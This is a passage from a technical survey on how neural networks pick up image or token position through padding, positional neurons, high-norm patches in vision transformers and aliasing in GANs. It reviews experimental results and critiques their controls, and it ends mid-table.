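This test picked out 81 filters in ResNet-50 (2.0 percent of those examined), 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7 percent) and 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7 percent). Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues generalize this to at least 1.5 to 3 percent of the filters in all deep convolutional networks, which is a broad claim to base on three networks. The count also depends on the cutoff. Lowering it to 0.4 raises ResNet-50's total from 81 to 193. Of the original 81, 38 are in the last two layers examined, where the feature maps are small and the test is less reliable.

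To test whether these padding-aware filters affect the output, the researchers switched only those 81 filters in ResNet-50 from zero to reflection padding. As a control, they did the same with 81 other filters from the same layers. They then summed the probability that each version of the network gave each class over the validation images. Changing the padding-aware filters lowered the total by 9 percent for drums and raised it by 10 percent for cheetahs. The total fell by about 7 percent or more for 25 classes, nearly all objects or places, and rose by a similar amount for 12 classes, of which 11 were animals. In the control, the total changed noticeably for only a few classes.

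However, the filters rarely determined the predicted label. Of the 5,000 images whose scores changed most, which made up a tenth of the set, only 67 received a different label.

The control is also weak because the researchers chose the 81 filters for their unusual responses at the border, so changing the border is bound to affect them more than random filters. The comparison shows that the class scores depend on these responses, but not that the network uses them to locate anything. The filters might instead correct for the damage that the artificial edge does to nearby features. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) found a sign of this in networks that increase image resolution. These networks learned to reduce the error near the border to roughly the same level with every type of padding, but their overall error was slightly higher with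 zero padding. We would expect this if compensating for the zeros takes up some of a network's capacity.

### How position survives global pooling

Global average pooling discards where in a feature map a channel responded but keeps which channel responded. If one channel responds only to objects on the left and another only to objects on the right, their averages still show which side an object is on.

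Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing a small photograph in one cell of a grid on a black canvas. They trained a ResNet-18 whose last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, so that the channel with the highest average gave the network's answer. A second version had an ordinary final layer but shuffled the channel averages at random before they reached it. The researchers also trained both versions to name the object, which belonged to one of ten classes. These are the accuracies with zero padding:

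| Grid | Location | Location, shuffled | Object | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Reflection and replication padding also gave 100 percent accuracy for location. Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, while object identity largely doesn't. The table supports the first claim better than the second. A shuffled list retains little more than overall properties such as its sum, which may be enough to separate ten objects but not 49 cells. On the 3 × 3 grid, with nine possible locations and ten possible objects, the shuffled network was slightly more accurate on location than on objects, although shuffling had reduced its location accuracy more.

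These networks learned location because they were trained to predict it. Islam and colleagues also decoded the cell from two frozen ResNet-18 networks, one trained to classify photographs and the other to label pixels. Here too, shuffling the channels prevented decoding.

They then tested whether DeepLabv3, a network that labels street scenes, uses such channels. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 100 to zero lowered the overlap score from 74.0 to 71.9 percent, while setting 100 random channels to zero lowered it to 73.4 percent. With 500 channels, the score fell to 64.7 percent for the top-ranked channels and 70.5 percent for random ones. Deleting the 100 top-ranked channels also did more harm than deleting random ones in three pedestrian detectors, though the difference was small in one of them.

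The network clearly depends on these channels, but they may not all carry position. Mirroring an image also turns a car that faces left into one that faces right, so a channel that detects left-facing cars would rank high even if it ignored location. Islam and colleagues raise this objection and repeat the ranking with mirrored filters. But mirroring every filter has the same effect on a channel's average as mirroring the image, apart from small offsets due to strides. The repeated rankings therefore compare nearly the same numbers as the original and can't show whether the channels carry position. Shifting the image would be a cleaner test.

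A more specific experiment avoids part of the problem by ranking channels twice, once using scenes with pedestrians only on the left and once using scenes with pedestrians only on the right. Deleting the top ten "left" channels lowered performance on the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while deleting the top ten "right" channels lowered it by 0.08. Both rankings use mirrored images, so a general preference for one orientation should affect them similarly.

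### Position neurons in language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in language models that respond to position almost regardless of the text. They studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward neurons output zero unless they are active, so the researchers could count how often each one was active at each of $T = 2{,}048$ positions. If $f_p$ is this frequency at position $p$ and $f$ the frequency overall, the mutual information between activity and position is

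$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

The mutual information between a neuron's activity (whether it is active or not) and its position in the text is 0 if position makes no difference. It is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for a neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05.

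In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active only in certain ranges of positions. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another, and together they cover the whole text. The larger models have no neurons that switch on and off in this way, and their positional neurons follow broader patterns.

OPT receives a learned vector for each position, so its positional neurons may only be passing on information its designers supplied. A 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained without position encodings is better evidence of an architectural artifact, because it also developed strongly positional neurons. Some were active only before or after a certain position, but none were of the alternating kind. Similar neurons may supply some of the position information that Haviv and colleagues' probes found in similar models. Voita and colleagues recorded when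 the neurons were active but did not disable them, so we don't know how much the model's predictions depend on them.

Information about position can also be spread over many neurons. Researchers look for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of these directions are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so researchers suspected they were by-products of training the dictionary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed these frequently active directions from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary. The new dictionary contained almost none, so they probably come from the language model itself.

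Several of these directions follow position. Sun and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each direction's strength and the distance from the BOS token, the last line break or the last period, and counted those with an absolute correlation above 0.4. Directions that follow the position in a sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10, while those that follow the distance from the BOS token occur throughout the model. Extra line breaks hardly affected the directions that follow the position in a paragraph, which suggests that they depend on where a paragraph really begins. The position in a sentence or paragraph can be inferred from the text, so only the distance from the BOS token is a candidate for an architectural artifact, and this evidence is also correlational.

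### Image patches that describe the whole image

In vision transformers, the vector for one image patch can hold information about the entire image. Besides the patch tokens, these models usually have a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Attention lets every token receive information from every other, so a patch's vector doesn't have to keep representing its own patch.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images. In the largest version, 2.37 percent of patches had a norm above 150, while most had a norm below 100. The spots appeared mainly in uniform background, where a patch looks much like its neighbors. The researchers trained linear probes on single patches:

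| Property the probe predicts | Ordinary patches | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Class of the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognize patches that contain little information and reuses their tokens as storage. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared.

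Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm patches to model size. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed their main results for the largest DINOv2 but found high-norm patches in smaller models too. Other designs behave differently. In PVT, a transformer that reduces resolution in stages, a probe read position from high-norm tokens with 100 percent accuracy. This score alone is not very informative, because a probe would reach it trivially if the highest-norm token were always in the same place.

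The cause of high-norm patches seems to involve both attention and a few neurons. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images. In one layer, they found fewer than ten neurons that were consistently very active at high-norm patches. They could move the high norm to any patch by copying such neurons' high activations there and setting them to zero elsewhere. Doing this with random neurons had little effect.

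*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) points to an earlier step. In a large DINOv2 model, the affected patches attended strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, before their norms rose sharply around layer 17. Ma and colleagues then limited how much any patch could attend to the class token.

| Limit on attention to the class token | Norm of affected patches | Norm of other background patches |
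|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 |

The steady decline is good evidence that information from the class token contributes to the high norms. But with this route blocked, the affected patches still had 2.5 times the norm of the other background patches, so that information can't be the only cause.

### Four assumptions to check

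Four assumptions that people often make when interpreting networks each fail in some of these models: that a unit responds only to content in its receptive field, that a feature at a location describes that location, that a heavily attended token holds content, and that a network uses any information a probe can read from it.

To explain a unit, analysts often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. If the unit is a padding-aware filter or a positional neuron, analysts may find a pattern in the content that is unrelated to the unit's function. The cause can also lie outside the unit's own window. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 filter that responds on the second row from the top, where its 3 × 3 window contains no padding, so the signal must come from an earlier layer. The signal disappears under reflection padding.

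Feeding a network a blank image is a quick test for position information, because any variation across the feature map must come from the architecture. But the test misses some cases, such as the one-pixel shift filter described earlier, which outputs zeros everywhere on a black image yet loses objects at the left edge. The analyst should therefore also move the same object to several places or, in a language model, put the same passage after openings of different lengths.

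High norms are the most visible problem for features tied to a location, but not the only one. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by how closely its vector resembled the class token. The highest-scoring patch was on the labeled object in 42.7 percent of images for a vision transformer and 68.4 percent for a convolutional ResNet. Hiding the highest-scoring half of the patches did not reduce the transformer's accuracy, so the pixels under those patches contributed little even though their vectors resembled the class token. Registers removed the high norms, but the highest-scoring patch was still on the object in only 41.5 percent of images.

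Position can distort these features as well. DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, uses RoPE, and *What DINO saw* suggests that this was meant to keep position out of the features. *INSID3* (2026) found that DINOv3's patches still tend to match patches at the same place in unrelated images, especially in the background, and that DINOv2's do so much less. *AutoRASOR* (2026) reports a similar bias for microscope images, where the material looks the same everywhere and position should be irrelevant. An analyst can test whether a feature describes the content at its location by hiding that part of the input and checking whether the feature changes. Subtracting the features of a blank image can remove a constant position pattern, but not position effects that depend on the image's content.

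Attention maps are misleading when the tokens don't hold what the analyst expects. In language models, the most attended token is often a BOS token whose vector is the same in every text. In vision transformers, the class token may attend to a patch of empty sky that holds information about the whole image. Registers make the maps look cleaner but don't necessarily make them more accurate. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, limited the class token's attention in the last layer of DINOv2 to either the patches or the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation as the full attention output. In the largest, the registers came closer than the patches did, so a map of attention over the patches showed little about where the output came from.

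Lappe and Giese also show why an analyst can wrongly conclude that a heavily attended token carries no information. In the largest model, the vectors of one register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few huge components dominated this comparison. The model's normalization scales these components down before attention, where differences between images can matter. Analysts should therefore compare vectors after normalization and test a token's importance by blocking attention to it.

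Probes have a similar limitation, because the same information is often present in many places. In a large DINOv2 model, Jiang and colleagues' linear classifiers identified the object correctly 73.3 percent of the time from a single central patch and 84.5 percent of the time from a high-norm patch. Both tokens contain information about the class, but these scores don't show which one the model relies on. Interventions provide better evidence. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms in OpenCLIP to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. When they instead set the neurons that produce the high norms to zero, accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. The model therefore needs these activations, but they don't have to be at the patches where they normally appear.

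Both methods need suitable controls. For probes, the control can be an untrained copy of the network, as in the DINOv3 test described earlier. For deletions, random units are a weak control if their activations are much smaller than those of the units under study, because removing large activations can disrupt a network whatever information they carry. Units with similar activation sizes would be a fairer control.

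## Experiments that change how image borders are handled

Researchers can train a network from scratch with layers that treat the image border differently, instead of deleting units from a trained one, and then check whether its answers still depend on location. Kayhan and van Gemert ran several experiments of this kind, starting with a harder version of their two-corner task.

### How far the border's effect reaches

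Researchers shrank 3,000 photographs to 56 × 56 pixels and pasted each one into the top-left and the bottom-right corner of a black square 112 pixels wide. They then added a black frame up to 512 pixels wide around the square and tested whether networks could still tell the corners apart. The wider the frame, the further the border's effect has to travel to reach the photograph.

ResNet-18 still succeeded with a frame 128 pixels wide. Every point in a standard 224 × 224 pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge, so the effect can cover the whole picture. BagNet-33, a ResNet variant whose units each take input from only 33 × 33 pixels, failed when the frame was wide, probably because no unit's input could then include both the photograph and the edge.

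The distance from the edge at which networks could classify locations also depended on their weights. Networks with random, frozen convolutional weights could do so fairly close to the edge, networks with frozen weights from ordinary ImageNet training could do so further away, and networks trained on the location task itself could do so furthest away. Training on photographs therefore makes location information from the border available further into the image, even when that training doesn't require the network to output a location. For the frozen networks, though, this is the same kind of evidence as a probe, since only the final classifier learned the task.

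Downsampling could also have helped the network distinguish the two corners. They are 56 pixels apart, which isn't a multiple of ResNet-18's overall stride of 32, so photographs in different corners line up differently with the coarser grid. But that cue is equally strong at every frame width, so it can't explain why a wider frame makes the task harder.

### A task where location is a shortcut

In the next experiment, location was only correlated with the answer. Each image showed a red block and a green block, both 4 × 4 pixels, on a 32 × 32 black background. The network had to identify which block was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were near the top whenever red was on the left and near the bottom whenever green was. The network could therefore learn to use either the blocks' order or their height.

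Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks with four convolutional layers and global max pooling, ten times for each kind of border handling. They tested the networks on images with the same heights as in training and on copies with the heights swapped.

| Border handling | Same heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (no padding) | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
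| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

When the heights were swapped, the network with valid convolution scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had learned the height and almost nothing else. The zero-padded network did nearly as badly. The swap made no difference to the networks with circular padding or full convolution, so they must have learned the order of the blocks.

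But they were less accurate on the matched images. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the especially low score of circular padding to the content it adds at the border. Circular padding seems particularly unsuited to this task because it joins the image's left and right edges. In an image 32 pixels wide, a green block 10 pixels to the right of a red one is then also 22 pixels to its left.

The swap changes only the height, so this is direct evidence that the networks use location. However, the height predicted the label perfectly during training, which rarely happens in real data. The result for full convolution also depends on the black background, as Lin and colleagues showed with their gray version.

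### Shifted photographs and small training sets

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether border handling matters for ordinary photographs by training four sizes of ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes, once with zero-padded same convolution and once with full convolution. They moved each test image diagonally by up to 64 pixels and measured how often the network predicted the same class for two randomly chosen shifts. They also tested BlurPool, which smooths feature maps before downsampling and so reduces the other main source of sensitivity to shifts.

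| Network | Same | Full | Same + BlurPool | Full + BlurPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

Full convolution increased every network's consistency by 1 to 2.5 points. It helped about as much as BlurPool, and using both helped more than either alone, which suggests that borders and downsampling are partly separate problems. Even the best network still changed its answer for about 7 percent of the pairs. Average accuracy over the shifts also rose, by 3.6 points for ResNet-34 but only 0.8 for ResNet-101.

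Full convolution helped most when there was little training data. With 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 reached 26.4 percent accuracy with same convolution and 31.1 percent with full convolution. When trained on all the images, the two performed similarly. On UCF101, a collection of 13,000 video clips of human actions, full convolution raised the accuracy of a three-dimensional ResNet-34 from 37.0 to 46.9 percent.

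Kayhan and van Gemert attribute this to accidental correlations between location and class in small datasets. If a class has only 50 photographs, the object may happen to be on the left in most of them, and a network that can detect location may learn to use it to predict the class. With more photographs, such correlations average out.

This is plausible, but full convolution changes more than the network's access to location. The filter covers edge pixels as often as central ones, so the network gets more use out of each image. Full convolution also enlarges the feature maps, which made ResNet-50 about 15 percent slower to train. Either change might help when data is scarce. The red-green test avoids this problem because it compares each network with itself.

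### Does a network without padding know where things are?

In 2020, Islam and colleagues instead removed the padding. They trained VGG16 from scratch with and without zero padding on tasks where location should help. When the network labeled the pixels of photographs, its overlap score was 23.1 percent with padding and 12.3 percent without. Another task was to find the most eye-catching object, scored by F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. Removing the padding lowered the F-measure on three test collections, from 0.78 to 0.36, from 0.66 to 0.32 and from 0.63 to 0.25.

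They took these drops as confirmation that zero padding is the key source of position information. In the 2021 follow-up, Islam and colleagues made the stronger claim that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". Yet in the red-green test, the network without padding relied on location the most.

The findings conflict partly because "position information" has two meanings. Islam and colleagues use a probe to predict the position of each cell in a feature map. Without padding, a blank image makes all the cells identical, so the probe cannot tell them apart. Kayhan and van Gemert test whether the whole network's output depends on where an object is. It can, even without padding, because unpadded layers apply their filters fewer times to pixels near the edge and may miss an object there.

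This loss could be severe in the red-green network, where three of the four layers have a stride of 2. With 3 × 3 filters and no padding, a network of this shape would reduce the image to a 2 × 2 map, and the bottom seven rows of pixels would not affect any unit in that map. The lower blocks were on average only 8 pixels from the bottom, so many would be partly or completely cut off. The network could then give one answer when both blocks are whole and the other when they aren't, without representing any coordinates.

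As Murase and colleagues objected, removing the padding shrinks VGG16's last feature map to a single cell, and a network can't draw an outline from one cell. This explains the drops in Islam and colleagues' from-scratch results more simply than missing position information does. The saliency scores fit this explanation. The unpadded network's average error per pixel was 0.48 on all three collections, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for the padded network. A uniform mid-gray map would have an error of 0.5 on any collection, so the unpadded network was probably producing something close to such a map.

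In the 2021 follow-up, enlarging the unpadded maps to their original size recovered most of the loss for labeling pixels on a black canvas. It helped much less with naming the object on a white canvas, where a VGG-11 scored 83.8 percent with padding, 66.5 percent without and 70.3 percent after enlargement. Lower resolution therefore does not explain the whole loss. Islam and colleagues also point out that enlargement can leave features slightly misaligned, by an amount that varies across the image, and that a network might infer position from this.

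Two of their other results suggest that much of the remaining loss has little to do with position. The table adds the unpadded networks to the texture and street-scene scores given earlier:

| Padding | Textures | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 81.7% | 74.0% |
| Reflection | 85.0% | 73.9% |
| None | 76.3% | 69.1% |

The network without padding did worst on the texture task, even though location should be irrelevant to texture. On street scenes it scored almost 5 points lower than the network with reflection padding, although the probe had detected hardly more position information with reflection padding than with none. Islam and colleagues attribute the texture result to filters that no longer cover the whole image. The same problem affects the street scenes, so removing padding is a poor way to measure how much a network benefits from position information.

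### Changing the border without changing the size

A better comparison keeps the feature maps the same size and changes only what surrounds them. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* does this with a network that predicts the paths of three billiard balls. The network runs convolutional layers over each video frame, cuts out the features at each ball's location, and predicts the balls' motion from these cutouts. The researchers replaced the input to the last group of convolutional layers with a constant, so a cutout could reveal a ball's position only if those layers produced different features in different places.

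A separate network was trained for each combination of input and padding. The table gives the error of short-term predictions. "Copied values" covers reflection, replication and circular padding.

| Input | Zeros, with biases | Zeros, no biases | Copied values, with or without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the real frames | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7–2.9 |
| All ones | 3.1 | 3.4 | 144 |
| All zeros | 3.0 | 144 | 144 |

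The results match the earlier proofs closely. On constant inputs, padding that copies existing values always failed, while zero padding failed only when the input was all zeros and the layers had no biases.

With zero padding, the network predicted almost as well from an empty input as from real video, so in that case it clearly used position information from the border. With real video, the type of padding made no difference. A network that can rely on padding may not need to when the image contains the same information.

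It is harder to explain why the network also did well, even with circular padding, when the input consisted of random numbers that changed at every training step. The paper's explanation is that the numbers differ from place to place. That would distinguish the cutouts from one another, but it wouldn't tell the network where on the table a ball is.

### Moving the zeros around

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Random Padding Data Augmentation*, proposed a way to make zero padding less informative. Ordinary padding of width 1 adds a line of zeros on all four sides. Random Padding instead randomly picks either the top or bottom and either the left or right, adds a line of zeros to each chosen side, and then repeats the process with a new random choice. The feature map is the same size as usual, but the zeros may all be at the top and left, for example, and the contents move by up to one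 pixel in each direction.

Using this method in the first padded layer of a ResNet-18 lowered its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 12.1 to 8.2 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error fell from 36.9 to 31.3 percent. On pictures of clothing, it fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning position keeps a network from learning how features relate to one another.

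The evidence that Random Padding removes position information comes from repeating Islam and colleagues' probe. With Random Padding in the first two padded layers of VGG16, the score for the horizontal ramp fell from 0.411 to −0.116 on a photograph and from 0.216 to 0.021 on a black image. These figures need caution, because Islam and colleagues' score for an ordinary VGG16 on a black image was 0.751, compared with 0.216 here, so the two setups must differ in some important way. For the central spot, the score on the photograph was −0.490, which indicates a strong inverse relation to the target rather than an absence of information. VGG16's other 11 convolutional layers also still had ordinary zero padding.

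There is another possible reason for the better accuracy. Because Random Padding moves the contents of the feature map, it resembles random cropping, a standard way to vary training images by shifting them. Yang and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 allow a comparison:

| Variation of the training images | Error, ordinary padding | Error, Random Padding | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.41% | 10.54% | 1.87 |
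| Flipping | 10.37% | 8.69% | 1.68 |
| Erasing parts | 11.03% | 8.89% | 2.14 |
| Cropping | 10.54% | 10.08% | 0.46 |
| Cropping, flipping and erasing | 7.83% | 7.21% | 0.62 |

Cropping alone gave the same error as Random Padding alone, and adding Random Padding to cropping lowered the error by only about half a point. Most of Random Padding's benefit therefore seems to come from showing the network shifted images. The remaining half point could reflect weaker position information, but testing this would require a version that shifts the contents while keeping the zeros evenly distributed.

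### When location is a fair cue

Location information can help a network trained on little data. When Murase and colleagues trained on only 10 chest X-rays instead of 156, adding each pixel's coordinates raised the overlap score from 0.881 to 0.902. The organs in these X-rays vary so little in position that giving every patient the average outline from the training set scores 0.812. The same method scores only 0.158 on their heart scans.

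Once Murase and colleagues shifted the test images sideways, the network without coordinates did better than the one with them. But it also lost accuracy when the shifts were large, so they infer that it too used position to some extent, perhaps from the padding.

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, compared how much position information helps on different datasets. They used vision transformers, which get position mainly from an encoding that researchers can leave out. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the models did better without the encoding, because a river or highway can lie anywhere in the frame. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they did much worse without it, because the task is to name the middle digit while its neighbors are also in view. On collections of ordinary photographs, they lost some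 accuracy, but less than on SVHN.

Photographs are the difficult case because an object's location is informative only while people keep framing their subjects the same way. *Corner Cases* (2025) confirms that objects in ImageNet tend to be large and centered, and finds that their size and location correlate with the strength of misleading background cues. A network that has learned to rely on the center of the image will do well on similar photographs but may fail on images from a camera that nobody aimed.

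Location is thus a legitimate cue only if its relation to the answer will still hold where people use the network. In the billiard experiment, an empty input was enough when every table was the same, but not when the tables varied. When the width of the table's borders varied between videos, the short-term error was 2.0 with an empty input and 1.1 with real frames. When there was also a movable bar across the table, the errors were 3.7 and 0.9.

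Designers who want a network to ignore location can also vary the training data instead of the border handling. Biscione and Bowers tested many convolutional networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) and found that only DenseNet-121 was invariant by design. All the others could learn invariance from ImageNet or, in some cases, from much simpler images in which every object appeared all over the canvas. But further training could destroy this learned invariance, whereas a network with circular padding and no downsampling is invariant whatever its weights are.

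## Border effects in trained detectors and image generators

The experiments so far used tasks designed to reveal border effects. In models built for practical use, people tend to discover these effects when they notice a failure. For example, a traffic-light detector found a small but clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. The car had moved forward a little, so the main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift.

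### A traffic light that vanishes between frames

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced the failure to zero padding. To find small objects, the detector uses 512 feature maps, each with 45 × 80 cells. For every cell, it computes one score for "traffic light" and another for "background".

The researchers first averaged these feature maps over all the test images. Averaging should blur the individual scenes, leaving at most broad patterns such as a brighter street area. But the averages also contained sharp lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

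To isolate the lines, they gave the network an all-zero image. The first layer's output was constant, but the second layer's differed along the outermost line of cells. This frame grew thicker with each layer, and from about the eighth layer on, its lines spread into the interior. Biases and zero padding had produced the same kind of border markers as in Hwang and Kang's proof, though nobody had designed this network to contain them.

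The lines affect detection because the detector computes its scores from weighted sums of the feature maps. On the blank image, the background score was unusually high and the traffic-light score unusually low in a horizontal band near the top, which biases the detector against a real light there. In one scene, a plainly visible light in the band scored only 7 percent, far below the cutoff for a detection. Shifting the whole scene up or down to move the light out of the band restored a high score. When the researchers placed a traffic light at one location after another, the detector failed exactly where the light lay in the band.

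They then replaced the zeros with symmetric padding, which mirrors the pixels at the border, including the outermost one. The band disappeared, and the scores became nearly uniform except for a regular ripple from the detector's grid and some weakness at the right and bottom borders. This evidence is unusually complete because the blank image revealed the artifact, the failures occurred where the artifact would lead us to expect them, and changing the padding removed both the artifact and the failures.

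Retraining the detector with symmetric padding also raised its average precision, a score that combines how many lights it finds with how many of its detections are correct:

| Required overlap with the true box | Zero padding | Symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.4% |

The band may not account for the whole gain. Symmetric padding also lets the filters use every pixel equally often, which could help with lights near the edges. Switching can also slow training and inference, which Alsallakh and colleagues note can be as much as 50 percent faster with zero padding than with other methods.

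The case shows that padding can cause a detector to miss a safety-relevant object some distance from the edge of the image. It doesn't show how common such blind spots are, because the researchers started from a known failure in a single model, and the position of the band depends on that model's weights. They report similar problems in face and mask detectors and in networks that label pixels or fill in missing parts of images, but these are selected examples, not a survey.

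### Padding that reaches only two sides

On the blank image, the frame looked different on each of the four sides, although the padding was the same all around. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute such asymmetries to downsampling layers that use the padding on only some sides.

Suppose a row of eight pixels is padded with a zero at each end, in positions 0 and 9. A three-wide filter with a stride of 2 centers on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. It covers the zero at position 0 when it starts, but its last placement covers pixels 6 to 8, so the zero at position 9 has no effect. With nine pixels, the second zero moves to position 10, and the filter also centers on position 9, so it uses the padding at both ends.

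In general, suppose a layer has filters of width $k$, stride $s$ and padding $p$ on each side, and turns $n_{\text{in}}$ positions into $n_{\text{out}}$. It uses all its padding only if

$$n_{\text{in}} + 2p = s\,(n_{\text{out}} - 1) + k.$$

For a filter of width 3, a stride of 2 and padding of 1, using the padding equally on every side requires an odd number of input positions. ResNet and MobileNet each have five downsampling layers, and all five meet this condition only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32. The standard ImageNet width of 224 gives inputs of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 positions, all even, so every downsampling layer skips a line of padding at the right and bottom. A width of 225 gives 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, all odd, so the layers use the padding equally.

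At 224 pixels, the filters therefore process zeros more often at the top and left during training. When Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the learned filters in each layer, some of the averages near downsampling layers were clearly lopsided. They retrained the networks at 225 pixels by adding one line of constant values on a randomly chosen side of each image. The averages became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose slightly:

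| Network | 224 × 224 | 225 × 225 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

For ResNet-50, the gain is about 180 of the 50,000 validation images. All five networks improved, which would happen by chance one time in 32, but the table doesn't show the variation between training runs. Two side effects of the extra line could also have helped. Choosing its side at random shifts the images by up to a pixel, which is a mild form of random cropping, and the extra line enlarges the last feature map from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 cells.

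Uneven padding seems to lower an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by well under one percentage point. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that the objects in ImageNet photographs mostly lie away from the border. A small average drop in accuracy does not guarantee that a detector works across the whole image, since a network can do well on a test set overall and still fail in one region.

They also suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why earlier studies found position information in convolutional networks. It can't be the whole explanation, because Islam and colleagues' probe could recover position from VGG16, which downsamples with 2 × 2 pooling and no padding and so has no imbalance at a width of 224. ResNet-152 does pad unevenly at this size, which may have contributed to its higher score on the same probe.

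### Texture that sticks to the screen

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator in StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, starts with a learned 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its resolution, with convolutional layers between the doublings. Ideally, the early layers place a head in the picture and the later layers add hair and skin.

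When the random numbers fed to an image generator change gradually, the head in the generated image turns, and the hair should turn with it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) observed in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* that much of the fine detail instead stays at the same pixels while the object moves behind it, which they call texture sticking. To show this in a still picture, they averaged many images generated from almost the same random numbers. Fur that moves with the animal should blur in the average, but StyleGAN2's fur stayed sharp.

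A layer can keep detail at a fixed pixel only if it has information about that pixel's position. Karras and colleagues identify image borders as one unintended source of this information. Another is the random per-pixel noise that StyleGAN2 adds to vary fine detail. The noise is tied to the pixel grid, so any detail a layer builds from it stays in place when the depicted object moves.

A less obvious source of positional information is aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent, and that vary with how the detail lines up with the grid. Activation functions cause aliasing because they can create sharp edges, and imperfect upsampling leaves faint traces of the coarser grid. The simplest upsampling copies every value into a 2 × 2 block, which lets later layers distinguish odd from even pixels. Each doubling of resolution therefore supplies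 one binary digit of each pixel coordinate, and the network can combine the digits from all the doublings into the pixel's absolute position. Downsampling in a classifier provides only an object's position relative to the coarser grid.

To measure the problem, Karras and colleagues replaced the learned starting grid with sine waves, which extend beyond the picture and which they could shift by any amount. They compared shifting this input before generation with shifting the finished image. If $g$ is the generator, $z$ its input, $t$ a shift and $I_{\max} = 2$ the range of pixel values, their score in decibels is

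$$\text{EQ-T} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{I_{\max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(t[z]) - t[g(z)])^2\big]}.$$

Each additional 20 decibels means the typical difference between the two images is ten times smaller. The table shows the score after each successive change to the generator. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The original StyleGAN2 had an FID of 5.14.

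| Change | FID | EQ-T | Typical error, share of pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves as input | 4.79 | 16.2 | 15% |
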